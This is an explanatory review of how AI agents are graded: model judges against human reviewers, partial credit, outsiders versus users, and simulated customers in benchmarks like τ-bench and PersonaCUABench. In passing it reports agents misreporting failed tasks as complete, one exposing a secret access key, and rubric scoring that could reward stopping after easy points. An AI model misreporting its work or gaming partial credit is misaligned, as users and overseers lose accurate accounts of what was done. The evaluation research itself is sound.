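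The table compares this judge and the human reviewers with the annotators' labels. The step figures are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and give rare answers as much weight as common ones.

| Level | Measure | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Subgoal | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Step | Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Step | Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Step | Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 |
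| Step | Average of the four | 95.4 | 82.0 |
| Subgoal | Correct final status | 95.6% | 94.1% |
| Task | 100 minus average error in the share of subgoals completed | 96.0 | 93.0 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent finished, but much worse at recognising why it got stuck. It called 5.1% of steps infeasible, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that the gap is partly a matter of interpretation, since a menu option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened submenu.

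Labelling errors limit what step labels can diagnose. According to the judge, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks advanced a subgoal, but only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's did. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the screenshots show MiniMax missing the button that closes a window. Claude Opus 5's rate was 89.0%, close enough to Opus 4.8's that errors in the progress labels could explain the difference.

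Despite these labels, the headline score gives no partial credit. It is the share of tasks on which the agent completed every subgoal that people considered feasible. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, while the paper reports 83.4% for the top Opus model on OSWorld. Stricter grading may explain the gap, but the tasks are also harder. They involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 on OSWorld, and some run on unusual versions of Linux. Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 77.7%, but the top six models are within 4 points of each other, too close to rank with 305 tasks.

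The team reports no agreement figure for this all-or-nothing verdict, which one misjudged subgoal can reverse. If errors were independent, the judge's 94.1% accuracy per subgoal would mean it graded all nine correctly in only 58% of runs, compared with 67% for a human reviewer. The verdicts are probably right more often than that, because errors tend to cluster and a mistake about a run that failed anyway often doesn't change the verdict.

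GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself below four Claude models, which the team takes as reassurance that it doesn't favor itself. However, the three GPT-5.6 models come first in the share of feasible subgoals completed, with about 93% each, compared with 91.0% for the best Claude model. The GPT-5.6 models may in fact come close to completing tasks more often, but the reassurance depends on which score is used.

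### Why judging each step alone is too lenient

A single screenshot is easier to judge than a run of hundreds, so judging the steps separately and adding up the results seems sensible. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tried this on tasks in a simulated iPhone. Its whole-run judge read every screenshot and action together. Its step-by-step judge saw one screenshot at a time, with the agent's action and reasoning, and a criterion counted as met if any step appeared to meet it. People graded the same 128 runs, which had 1,094 criteria in total.

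| | Whole-run judge | Step-by-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria wrongly denied | 69 | About 20 (calculated from accuracy) |
| Kappa, criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Kappa, task success | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The any-step rule explains much of this. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly crediting an unmet criterion at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 26% over 30 steps and 95% over 300. Credit is also permanent, so an agent that adds the right item and later deletes it keeps its point. The *OSWorld-Pro* judge also labels individual steps, but it reads them all together and can take later events into account.

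The *iOSWorld* runs stopped after 50 steps at most, so the result doesn't show that a whole-run judge would cope with 500.

The whole-run judge's errors also depended on the type of criterion. It made none on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but erred on about 15% of the 166 about a report or an answer. A team could therefore raise its judge's agreement with people by adding trivial criteria to the rubric, without making the judge any better at grading the reports and answers that the user will read.

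### Long runs and disagreements about process

Run length also affects judges that give a single verdict. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, the older judges agreed less with people as Operator's runs grew longer.

OSWorld 2.0 largely avoids this problem by scoring the final state, but the score leaves out what the agent did along the way. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab and exposed a secret access key in the process. Yuan and colleagues report such side effects separately because they may not affect the task score.

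People also agree less on how well an agent worked (process) than on whether it succeeded (outcome). In the study by Rosset and colleagues, kappa between graders was 0.36 to 0.45 for process and 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. The Universal Verifier reached 0.43 for process. A grader who scores process has to decide how much effort to expect from the agent.

Agreement is much higher in *OSWorld-Pro* partly because its questions are narrower. Two people can usually agree on whether a click created a slide. Task selection also raised agreement, because annotators skipped every task whose goal wasn't fully explicit, and the team left out tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on each other. Ordinary requests are often vaguer than the tasks that remained.

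The loss in reliability is usually acceptable for debugging, because a developer who reads that an agent got stuck at step 140 can open the screenshot and check. A ranking can't be checked this way, and more runs won't correct it if the judge systematically undervalues one agent's way of working.

### Points for work the user can't use

Partial credit can also give a useless result a respectable score. In one *iOSWorld* task, GPT-5.4 was asked to book a ride. It reported the fare and arrival time correctly and scored 0.80, but it stopped before pressing "Request", so no ride was booked. On an *Odysseys* task, Opus 4.6 spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for a birthday weekend in New York and never wrote the plan the user had asked for.

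Averages can hide the same problem. *Odysseys* measures efficiency by dividing each run's rubric score by its number of steps. GPT-5.4 mini gets 1.12% per step and Opus 4.6 gets 1.06%, although GPT-5.4 mini fully completed only 10.5% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 44.5%. An agent can do well on this measure by collecting the easy points and stopping. *Odysseys* also suggests using rubric scores to train weaker models, which would get no reward from a yes-or-no verdict. That is an advantage, but it could also teach a model to stop after the easy points.

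Some unfinished work is still useful. In one *Odysseys* task, the agent has to make a spreadsheet of ten knee surgeons in New York, and a user who gets eight can look up the other two. But an expense claim with one wrong amount may be less useful than no claim, because the user first has to find the mistake. The spreadsheet and the claim could still earn the same share of the points. Yuan and colleagues therefore use full completion as their main score and report partial credit beside it, which suits a user deciding whether to hand over a whole job.

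## Does an outside grader's verdict match the user's own?

Outside graders match the user's own verdict roughly 60% to 75% of the time in the few studies that compare the two, on questions with two to four possible answers. Almost all of this evidence comes from search and chat systems. For web agents, the only direct comparison seems to cover about 20 tasks, and the people who set the tasks voted on which of two agents had done better, not on whether either had completed its task. Studies of agents usually report how often graders agree with each other, which can be a poor guide to the user's verdict.

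### Graders can agree and still be wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest train ticket for each of ten trips. The user always travels with a bicycle but never mentions it. The agent buys the cheapest ticket six times. Two graders who check only the price accept those six runs and reject the other four. Half of the trains in each group carry bicycles, so the user is happy with five of the ten tickets.

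| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders accept | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both graders reject | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The graders agree with each other on all ten runs, so their kappa is 1. They agree with the user on only five, as expected by chance (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5), so their kappa with the user is 0. Telling the graders about the bicycle would help, but adding a third grader who checks the price would not. The user can't use the ticket, though the agent is hardly to blame for a wish the user never mentioned.

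Something similar happened in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024). People at a university brought their own questions to a chat service in which another person played the search system, then rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Three outside annotators read each conversation and rated it from the user's point of view. If they disagreed, they reviewed the conversation, saw each other's ratings and finally discussed it.

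| Stage | Kappa among annotators | Same rating as the user | Same, with the top two ratings merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| After seeing each other's ratings | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |

After discussion, the annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their verdicts were hardly any closer to the user's. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 159 conversations, in which the number of exact matches with the user rose from 53 to 55. Zhuge and colleagues recommend debate for coding projects. Graders can use it to settle whether a program meets a written requirement, but not to discover a wish that none of them knows about.

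Agreement without discussion was a better predictor of the user's rating. When all three annotators independently gave the same rating, again counting the top two ratings as one, the user also gave it in 91% of cases. When only two agreed, the user gave the same rating as those two in 68%. Some of this difference probably comes from easy conversations that anyone would rate the same way.

Chu and colleagues also examined 33 conversations in which the user's and the annotators' ratings differed by at least two points, and the user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. The most common complaint was that replies were too short to be useful, but two users complained that replies came too slowly. A grader who reads the transcript afterwards or steps through a recorded run doesn't have to wait for each reply.

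### Hard cases for the reasonable user

Rosset and colleagues assume in their reasonable-user standard that users care most about their primary intent, forgive small slips and object to side effects they didn't ask for. Each of these assumptions will be wrong for some users.

| Case | Verdict under these assumptions | A user it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a table through Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable | Probably success | Someone who wanted to use a Resy gift card |
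| The agent reports a price of $5.95 as $6 | Success | Someone choosing between $5.95 and $6.05 |
| The agent leaves out the second venue of the NeurIPS conference | Unclear | A researcher who can travel only to Mexico City |
| The agent buys the right product and an extra warranty | Failure | Someone who is glad to have the warranty |

The first assumption is hard to apply in the Resy case. Users are supposed to be flexible about the platform "unless otherwise stated", but a user who names Resy has arguably stated otherwise. Rosset and colleagues also include silently switching away from a specified platform in their list of error types for diagnosing failures. Two careful graders could therefore follow the same guidelines and reach opposite verdicts. If the agent explained that Resy had no tables left, the user could then decide whether to keep the booking.

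Whether rounding matters depends on why the user wants the price. Rounding is harmless if they want a rough idea of what lunch costs, but it could hide which of two products is cheaper. The user asking about NeurIPS might mainly want to learn where the main event is or to find a place to attend, and it isn't clear from the question which.

Unlike in the other cases, the assumption about the warranty could lead a grader to fail a run that the user would accept. This is usually the safer mistake, because passing many such runs could teach an agent to spend people's money without asking.

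A grader can also see evidence that the user doesn't. In one case, an agent asked to find female cardiologists listed suitable doctors without saying that they were women. Rosset and colleagues count this as a success because photographs in the screenshots appear to confirm the doctors' gender. A user who receives only the list would have to look up each doctor to check.

Rosset and colleagues offer no survey data to support their assumptions about what users forgive. Even accurate data would leave a limit on how well outsiders can do. If 70% of users would accept the OpenTable booking, a grader who gives one verdict for everybody can be right about at most 70% of them. In general, if a share q of users would accept a result, the best possible accuracy without knowing more about the user is

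maximum accuracy = max(q, 1 − q)

Giving graders information about the particular user can raise this limit on agreement, but training them more can't. Low agreement with users may therefore mean that graders were careless or that users want different things.

### What search research found

Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced this problem for decades, because the person who judges whether a page is relevant is rarely the one who wanted the information. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared judgments from people who had written the search topics, subject experts who hadn't, and people who were neither. Agreement between the groups was low. Switching groups changed the search systems' scores and rankings slightly but consistently, and the researchers concluded that people without expertise may not be adequate substitutes.

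*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) had two new annotators rejudge the results for each topic in an established collection. They often disagreed about individual documents, but the ranking of the search systems stayed stable. However, when the researchers scored human judgments as if they were a search system's output, the best systems' scores were indistinguishable from the humans'. Further gains on that collection may therefore only mean that a system has adapted to the official judges' preferences. Agents could adapt to a benchmark's graders in the same way if those graders share a particular idea of success.

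Disagreement between a query's owner and other raters doesn't show who is right, so Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, designed comparisons in which one set of results was better on average. Paid search raters submitted 23,530 queries that they had once made for their own purposes. The owner of a query and up to five other raters then saw two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if the query were theirs. The raters could recognise their own queries only from memory.

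In five of the six experiments, the researchers had deliberately made one set of results worse. In one of these, both sets began with Google's top result, but the better set continued with results 12 to 20 and the worse set with results 42 to 50. Neither set matched Google's usual first page, so owners couldn't just pick the one they remembered. In all five, owners preferred the better set more consistently than the other raters did. This is good evidence that knowing what you wanted makes you a more accurate judge.

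The sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Outside raters disliked the change, but the owners' ratings and data from live traffic were both much closer to neutral. Chouldechova and Mease admit they can't make a convincing case from this one result, partly because they couldn't reveal what the change was.

### Feedback from chat users

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback that users of a Chinese AI assistant gave on replies to their own requests. Its test of judges contains 2,000 of these replies, half with positive feedback and half with negative. Three people with more than three years' experience in customer service each judged a set of 50 replies, also evenly split, without seeing the feedback. They agreed with the users in 66%, 68% and 74% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so their kappa with the users was between 0.32 and 0.48.

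The best of 26 off-the-shelf models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the users' own verdicts 75.3% of the time. With only 50 cases per person, this isn't clearly better than the human judges, and the model's errors were less balanced. It recognised 89.1% of the replies that had satisfied users but only 61.5% of those that hadn't, while the human judges recognised 72% to 76% of the unsatisfactory replies. All 26 models were biased towards judging users satisfied.

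When Hong and colleagues told five models to infer the user's knowledge, goal and mood from the conversation before judging, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points. They also trained a model on about 17,000 replies with real feedback, and it reached 77.2% accuracy.

Some of those mistakes may be in the feedback. Users rarely press the dislike button. Hong and colleagues found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 conversations, so they also inferred dissatisfaction from behaviour, such as repeating a question or moving on too quickly to have read the reply. But a user who rephrases a question may simply have thought of a better one.

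### People who set tasks for web agents

There is very little direct evidence about web agents, and there seems to be none about agents that control a whole computer. *BrowserArena* selected 25 tasks that participants had submitted and showed the same pairs of runs to new participants, who could choose either agent or a tie. The new participants' majority vote matched the verdict of the person who had set the task 63.2% of the time.

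The 63.2% figure probably leaves out six of the 25 tasks, because 12 out of 19 gives 63.2% and no whole number out of 25 does. With 19 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 81%. GPT-4o matched the original voters 68% of the time when it saw the replays and 79% when it read only the text record. These figures fit 13 and 15 of the same 19 tasks, which are too few to show whether a model or a group of outsiders predicts the task-setter better.

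All the disagreements involved ties. When the researchers removed tie votes and forced a choice between the two agents, the majority always chose the same one as the task-setter. Outsiders could apparently tell which run was better, but differed from the task-setter on how large a difference had to be to matter. This is more encouraging for rankings than for yes-or-no verdicts, because a grader deciding whether a task is done must also set a threshold.

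Both groups also differ from ordinary users and graders. The task-setters were paid to think of tasks and may not have needed the results. The new voters spent an average of 57 seconds on each pair, while the coding experts in the study by Zhuge and colleagues spent 7 minutes on each run.

### Programmers who would have to keep the code

In software projects, the people who receive an agent's work are the maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a shared program. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, uses automated tests to check whether an agent's change solves the problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass these tests.

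The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the tests' pass rate, according to the developer news site daily.dev. They rejected some changes because the code was poorly written and others because it broke unrelated code or failed to do its main job.

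Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review changes written by people and used the results as a baseline. If maintainers accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the agents' changes, for example, the adjusted acceptance rate for agents would be 50%. The finding that about half would be rejected already includes this adjustment.

These tests were too lenient by the recipients' standard, whereas the checkers for web and desktop tasks mostly reject work that graders consider successful. One reason may be that the maintainers also judged things the tests didn't cover. Graders of web runs usually judge whether the agent met the request, and nobody has asked the recipients of web agents' work whether they would keep it.

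A maintainer isn't always the person who wanted the change. Someone who reported a bug may be happy with any fix that works, while the maintainer has to work with the code for years. A manager's assistant might also approve a hotel booking that the manager, who has to stay there, would reject.

METR cautions that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better.

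### When the user is wrong

Users often don't know what the agent did, even though they know what they want. In the run where the agent was asked for the cheapest Porsche 911 and missed a cheaper one, a user would have received a suitable car at a plausible price. With little reason to search further, that user might well say the task was done. An outside grader who rejected the run would disagree with the user but would be right that the agent hadn't met the request.

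Users can also believe a false report. The highest-ranked agent in *BrowserArena* used DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five models that couldn't process screenshots. In a separate test on the BBC's website, R1 never detected the privacy banner covering part of the page, yet it marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. Perhaps users voted for it because its reports sounded successful. But they voted on other tasks, and R1 could read a page's elements as text, so it may have done some of the work on the BBC site despite the banner.

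Users can easily see that a reply is too long, but noticing a factual error takes knowledge or checking. Among the 1,000 unsatisfactory replies that Hong and colleagues analysed, 34.3% were mainly too long or repetitive and 11.0% contained a factual error. The second figure may understate how often the assistant was wrong. Both figures are approximate because a model assigned the reasons for dissatisfaction.

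Even people who define a task carefully make mistakes when they judge the results. Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, wrote search topics and judged which web pages were relevant. Two outsiders also judged each page, and they accepted more pages. When the researchers rechecked pages that only the outsiders had accepted, they judged almost half of them relevant. Knowing that others had accepted these pages may have influenced the researchers, but they also knew best what they had been looking for.

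A good comparison for agents would therefore ask users twice. People would submit tasks they need done and give a yes-or-no verdict on receiving the result. They would then watch a replay, read a list of possible problems and answer again, while outside graders judged the same runs independently. The change in the users' answers would show how much they had missed at first. Any remaining disagreement with the graders would be better evidence of wishes that the graders didn't know about. If users and graders agreed about 75% of the time, around 290 runs would be enough to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points.

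## Can a simulated user judge an agent's work?

It takes time to find people who need a task done and will let an untested agent do it. Many benchmarks therefore use a simulated user, a model with a private description of what the person wants and sometimes a profile of who they are. When researchers replaced these models with real people, agents usually succeeded less often and got lower ratings for conversation quality.

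A simulated user's mistakes can change what the agent does as well as make the verdict wrong. If it gives the agent the wrong year, for example, the agent may search for the wrong flight. A model judge's mistakes can affect only the verdict, because it reads the record after the run has finished. But the simulated user knows more than an outside judge usually does, because it still has the private description when it rates the result.

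### A customer that talks and a checker that scores

Dialogue-system researchers had used rule-based simulated users for years. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave the role to a language model to test agents that use software tools. The agent works in customer service for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It can read and change database records and must follow a written policy. GPT-4 plays the customer and sees only the chat, not what the agent does in the database.

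In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she'll take whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose, and the return saves more ($54.04, compared with $41.64 for the exchange).

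The simulated customer ends the conversation but doesn't judge it. A checker computes

reward = database correct × information given

where each factor is 0 or 1. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain both amounts. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until they were confident that only one final database state could be right. Even so, an agent can get full marks after breaking the shop's rules, for example by returning the bottle without asking her to confirm.

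The simulated customer can still affect the score. When Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguity in the customer's instruction and blamed the agent for the rest. In one example of an agent error, though, the simulated customer had approved the wrong lamp without checking its features. The researchers argue that real customers do this too and that the agent has to cope with it.

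Later benchmarks kept the basic design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as people do when technical support asks them to try something. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer with an agent that searches, books and cancels.

### The same task from different people

In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues also let the simulated user rate the result. They took 74 tasks from two existing benchmarks: 38 ask for information from live websites and 36 require an action on a copy of a website. Each of 11 domains, such as travel and health, has four personas, for a total of 44: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. The agent gets each task in five versions: the original instruction and one request from each of the domain's four personas. They tested nine models as agents, for a total of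 3,330 runs.

GPT-5.6-terra simulates all the users. Its prompt presents the original instruction as an expert's checklist of what would fully satisfy the person, and lets the model leave out anything this person wouldn't think to mention. The agent may ask up to five questions.

| Who asks | Task completion | Average satisfaction, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 4.04 |
| Expert | 0.504 | 3.59 |
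| Practical user | 0.445 | 3.33 |
| Young adult | 0.414 | 3.42 |
| Older adult | 0.402 | 3.10 |

Across the four groups, completion averaged 0.441, a drop of 36%. But completion here means the share of requirements met from the *original* instruction, which the agent never saw. Li and colleagues classified the 1,230 persona runs that scored lower than the same agent's run on the original instruction:

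| Main reason for the lost points | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the missed requirements | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had mentioned | 2.1% |

So in at least 28% of these runs, the request had changed and the agent's work wasn't necessarily worse. One instruction named three businesses, but the older user asked only for a nearby gym. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user but met none of the original requirements. An agent that did exactly what every user said would still score below 1, so the fall to 0.441 overstates how badly the agents served these users.

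A run could also meet every requirement and still miss the top rating. Of the 646 persona runs that met every requirement, only 62.7% got the top rating, compared with 84.1% for the original instruction. The rating method may explain part of this gap, because the model rated the original requests without a profile and so had fewer preferences to check.

### The unsent offer

The older user on the freelancing site, who wanted a fixed price confirmed first, gave 5 out of 5 when an agent built on MiniMax M3 left the offer unsent. The same user gave 2 out of 5 to an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that stopped at the same point, even though it returned a draft offer of $1,800 and said clearly that it hadn't sent it. The user gave the lower score because they still wanted the hire.

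The model playing the user answers with some randomness, and the two agents' messages may have differed. The timing of the rating also matters a great deal, as the two ratings for the 343 action runs that lost points show:

| Run | Rating at delivery | Judged done | Rating after seeing the site | Judged done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped because the user asked it to (138) | 3.69 | 62% | 1.86 | 7% |
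| Other failure, misreported by the agent (75) | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Other failure, reported accurately (130) | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

A real person who had asked for a draft wouldn't be surprised to find the offer unsent. The simulated user marks the agent down because it still has the original instruction to send the offer. As a result, an agent that stops when told to gets a lower second rating than one that fails and misreports the failure. Li and colleagues therefore use the first rating to measure whether the agent served the user.

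The first rating has the opposite weakness, since the user relies largely on what the agent says. Simulated users judged 56% of the 800 failed action runs with personas done at delivery and 27% done once they saw the site, although the second ratings cover only tasks meant to change something there. No single moment gives a rating that both accounts for the user's request to stop and catches a false report. A better second rating might show the simulated user the site but not the original instruction, so that the user could compare the result only with what it had actually asked for.

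### How the ratings compare with people's

Two human annotators rated the results of 990 runs across 22 of the tasks. They read the conversation, the agent's answer, the titles and addresses of the open tabs, and the user's profile, but not the original instruction. Li and colleagues compared the annotators' ratings with those of the simulated user and an outside model judge. The kappa in this table is weighted, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

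| Rating compared with the annotators' | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, at delivery | 37.5% and 37.3% | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Simulated user, after seeing the site | 32.1% and 36.4% | 0.33 and 0.30 |
| Outside model judge | 48.6% and 58.2% | 0.52 and 0.60 |

At delivery, the simulated user's rating was within one point of each annotator's in nearly 80% of cases. This is a lenient measure of agreement on a five-point scale, because someone who always answered 3 would be within one point of every rating from 2 to 4.

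GPT-5.6-terra was both the simulated user and the outside judge, so the difference in agreement comes from the role, not the model. The outside judge could read the original instruction, but its prompt told it to judge the agent by what the person had said, as the annotators did. The simulated user judged by everything it was supposed to want. In the DeepSeek run, the user asked for a price check and the agent provided one, so the task looks complete to an outsider, but not to the simulated user, because the hire it was supposed to want hadn't happened.

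Li and colleagues point out that the simulated user's ratings track success better than the outside judge's. For a randomly chosen pair of action runs, one successful and one failed, the simulated user's rating at delivery is higher for the successful run 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 56% for the outside judge and 50% for guessing. After the simulated user sees the site, its figure is 76%. But "success" here means meeting the original instruction, and only the simulated user was told to want everything in it, so some of its advantage comes from the setup.

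The annotators are also outsiders, and outsiders often misjudge what real users think. So their disagreement with the simulated user doesn't show whose judgment is closer to that of a real older adult who wants to hire a freelancer.

### When real people play the customer

Two teams have replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each participant four of 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o was always the agent. They had chosen the tasks by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picking three tasks at each level of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer on these tasks is therefore 50%.

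With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close because larger differences partly cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues measure these with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent's success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

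The first gap is probably overstated. An agent with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "0%" tasks would have looked easier if the team had run the simulation again. This doesn't explain the second gap, because the agent's average over all retail tasks was about 68%, and a rerun would more likely have raised the success rates on those tasks than lowered them.

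The results also varied between groups of people:

| American participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Aged 55 or over, Standard American English | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| Aged 55 or over, African American Vernacular English | 33.4% | 20.5 |

A benchmark with one simulated customer reports a single score for all of these people, and that score also depends on which model plays the customer. Over all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

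In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, which the researchers attributed to those models' trouble following the instructions.

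The simulated customers talked differently. These are shares of the customer's turns, measured with word lists and text patterns, so they are approximate:

| | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might open by saying only that they need help with a return. A model playing the customer tends to give the name, email address and order number at once, which makes the agent's job easier. Zhou and colleagues combine behaviour, success rates and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while one group of people measured against the others scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike.

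The models rated the agent more generously than people did on some questions but not on others. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher for how human it seemed and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on scales with three to five options. But it rated task success slightly lower, by 0.15 points.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's checker. Among the conversations it passed, they judged 67% successful, compared with 70.6% among those it failed. The checker's pass rate was 63.6%, which gives a kappa of about −0.04, no better than chance. The checker isn't necessarily wrong when they disagree. The participants saw only the chat, so they could believe the agent had made a refund when it hadn't. When the agent correctly refuses something the shop's policy forbids, the checker passes it, but the customer may well say the task wasn't done.

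The human participants in both studies were also playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with human customers and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the failures with human customers reflect how people really talk, but others may have occurred because participants skipped part of an instruction that didn't matter to them. Someone who really wanted a refund would probably have remembered to ask for it. The human success rates may therefore be somewhat lower than real customers' would be, and the gap between people and models somewhat too wide.

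### Checking the simulator

A simulated user can contradict its own instructions, so some teams check its side of the conversation. Ma and colleagues have a separate model judge whether the simulated user in MM-ToolSandBox passed on every important detail, sounded natural, stayed consistent and delivered the right images. It has to pass all four tests. To validate this, one person labelled 100 runs:

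| | Person: user behaved well | Person: user failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: user behaved well | 73 | 6 |
| Judge: user failed | 17 | 4 |

The judge caught only 4 of the 10 failures, and 17 of its 21 alarms were false. It agreed with the person 77% of the time (kappa 0.14), but a judge that approved everything would have agreed 90% of the time.

Ma and colleagues then removed every run in which this judge had found fault with the simulated user, and report that the ranking of the agents stayed the same. But in their published scores, two Qwen models swap places, though they were almost tied before and after. The nearly stable ranking is weak reassurance, because the filter probably left most of the bad conversations in. There may be few of these, however, since the person found fault with the simulated user in only 10% of runs.

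Li and colleagues found that their simulated users contradicted their assigned profiles in 11.1% of the persona runs, often because an expert who was supposed to want every detail asked for a short answer. Excluding these runs hardly changed the drop in completion. The simulated users' answers to agents' questions were a bigger problem, since 78% added details that weren't in the task and 9% conflicted with it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The run with the original instruction, in which the agent asked nothing, succeeded.

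An agent can score lower on a benchmark like this for asking a sensible question. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its completion on the original action tasks fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five runs went from success to failure because the simulated user had added a requirement of its own. One run went from failure to success.

More lifelike instructions don't reliably fix such problems. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated customer to be less polite brought results closer to those with real people for some of the groups where the match had been worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

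### What simulation is good for

Despite these faults, simulated users make some experiments affordable. Li and colleagues estimate that playing the users' side of the conversations and judging all 3,330 runs cost $202, or about 6 cents per run, not counting the opening requests. The agents cost an average of $1.60 per run. By comparison, expert grading of coding projects cost an estimated $8 per run.

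They also allow exact repetition. Yao and colleagues measure an agent's reliability as the chance that it succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of only 54% (15 ÷ 28). On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%. A person who has explained the same return to an agent seven times won't explain it like a new customer the eighth time.

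Simulated users also give researchers more control. Li and colleagues reused identical opening requests to test whether GPT-6 Astra did better when it could read the user's profile. Completion changed by −0.027 on information tasks and +0.028 on action tasks, so the profile didn't recover the lost points. Since the users were the same in both conditions, their exaggerated politeness is unlikely to explain the result. A claim that older adults are less satisfied than experts is much less reliable, because it depends on how one model portrays older adults.

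It isn't yet clear whether simulated users at least rank agents correctly. A simulated customer who makes the task easier for every agent by the same amount would raise all the scores without changing the ranking. But a customer who volunteers everything gives little help to an agent that is good at asking for missing information, and that agent could lose its lead over one that never asks. Neither study with real customers can settle this, because each tested people with only one agent. Both studies also used customer-service chats, so their numbers may not apply to web or computer-use agents.

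Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Researchers should report whether the agents still rank in the same order. For PersonaCUABench, real older adults, students and experts would have to make the requests, because the two annotators rated only conversations that a model had written.
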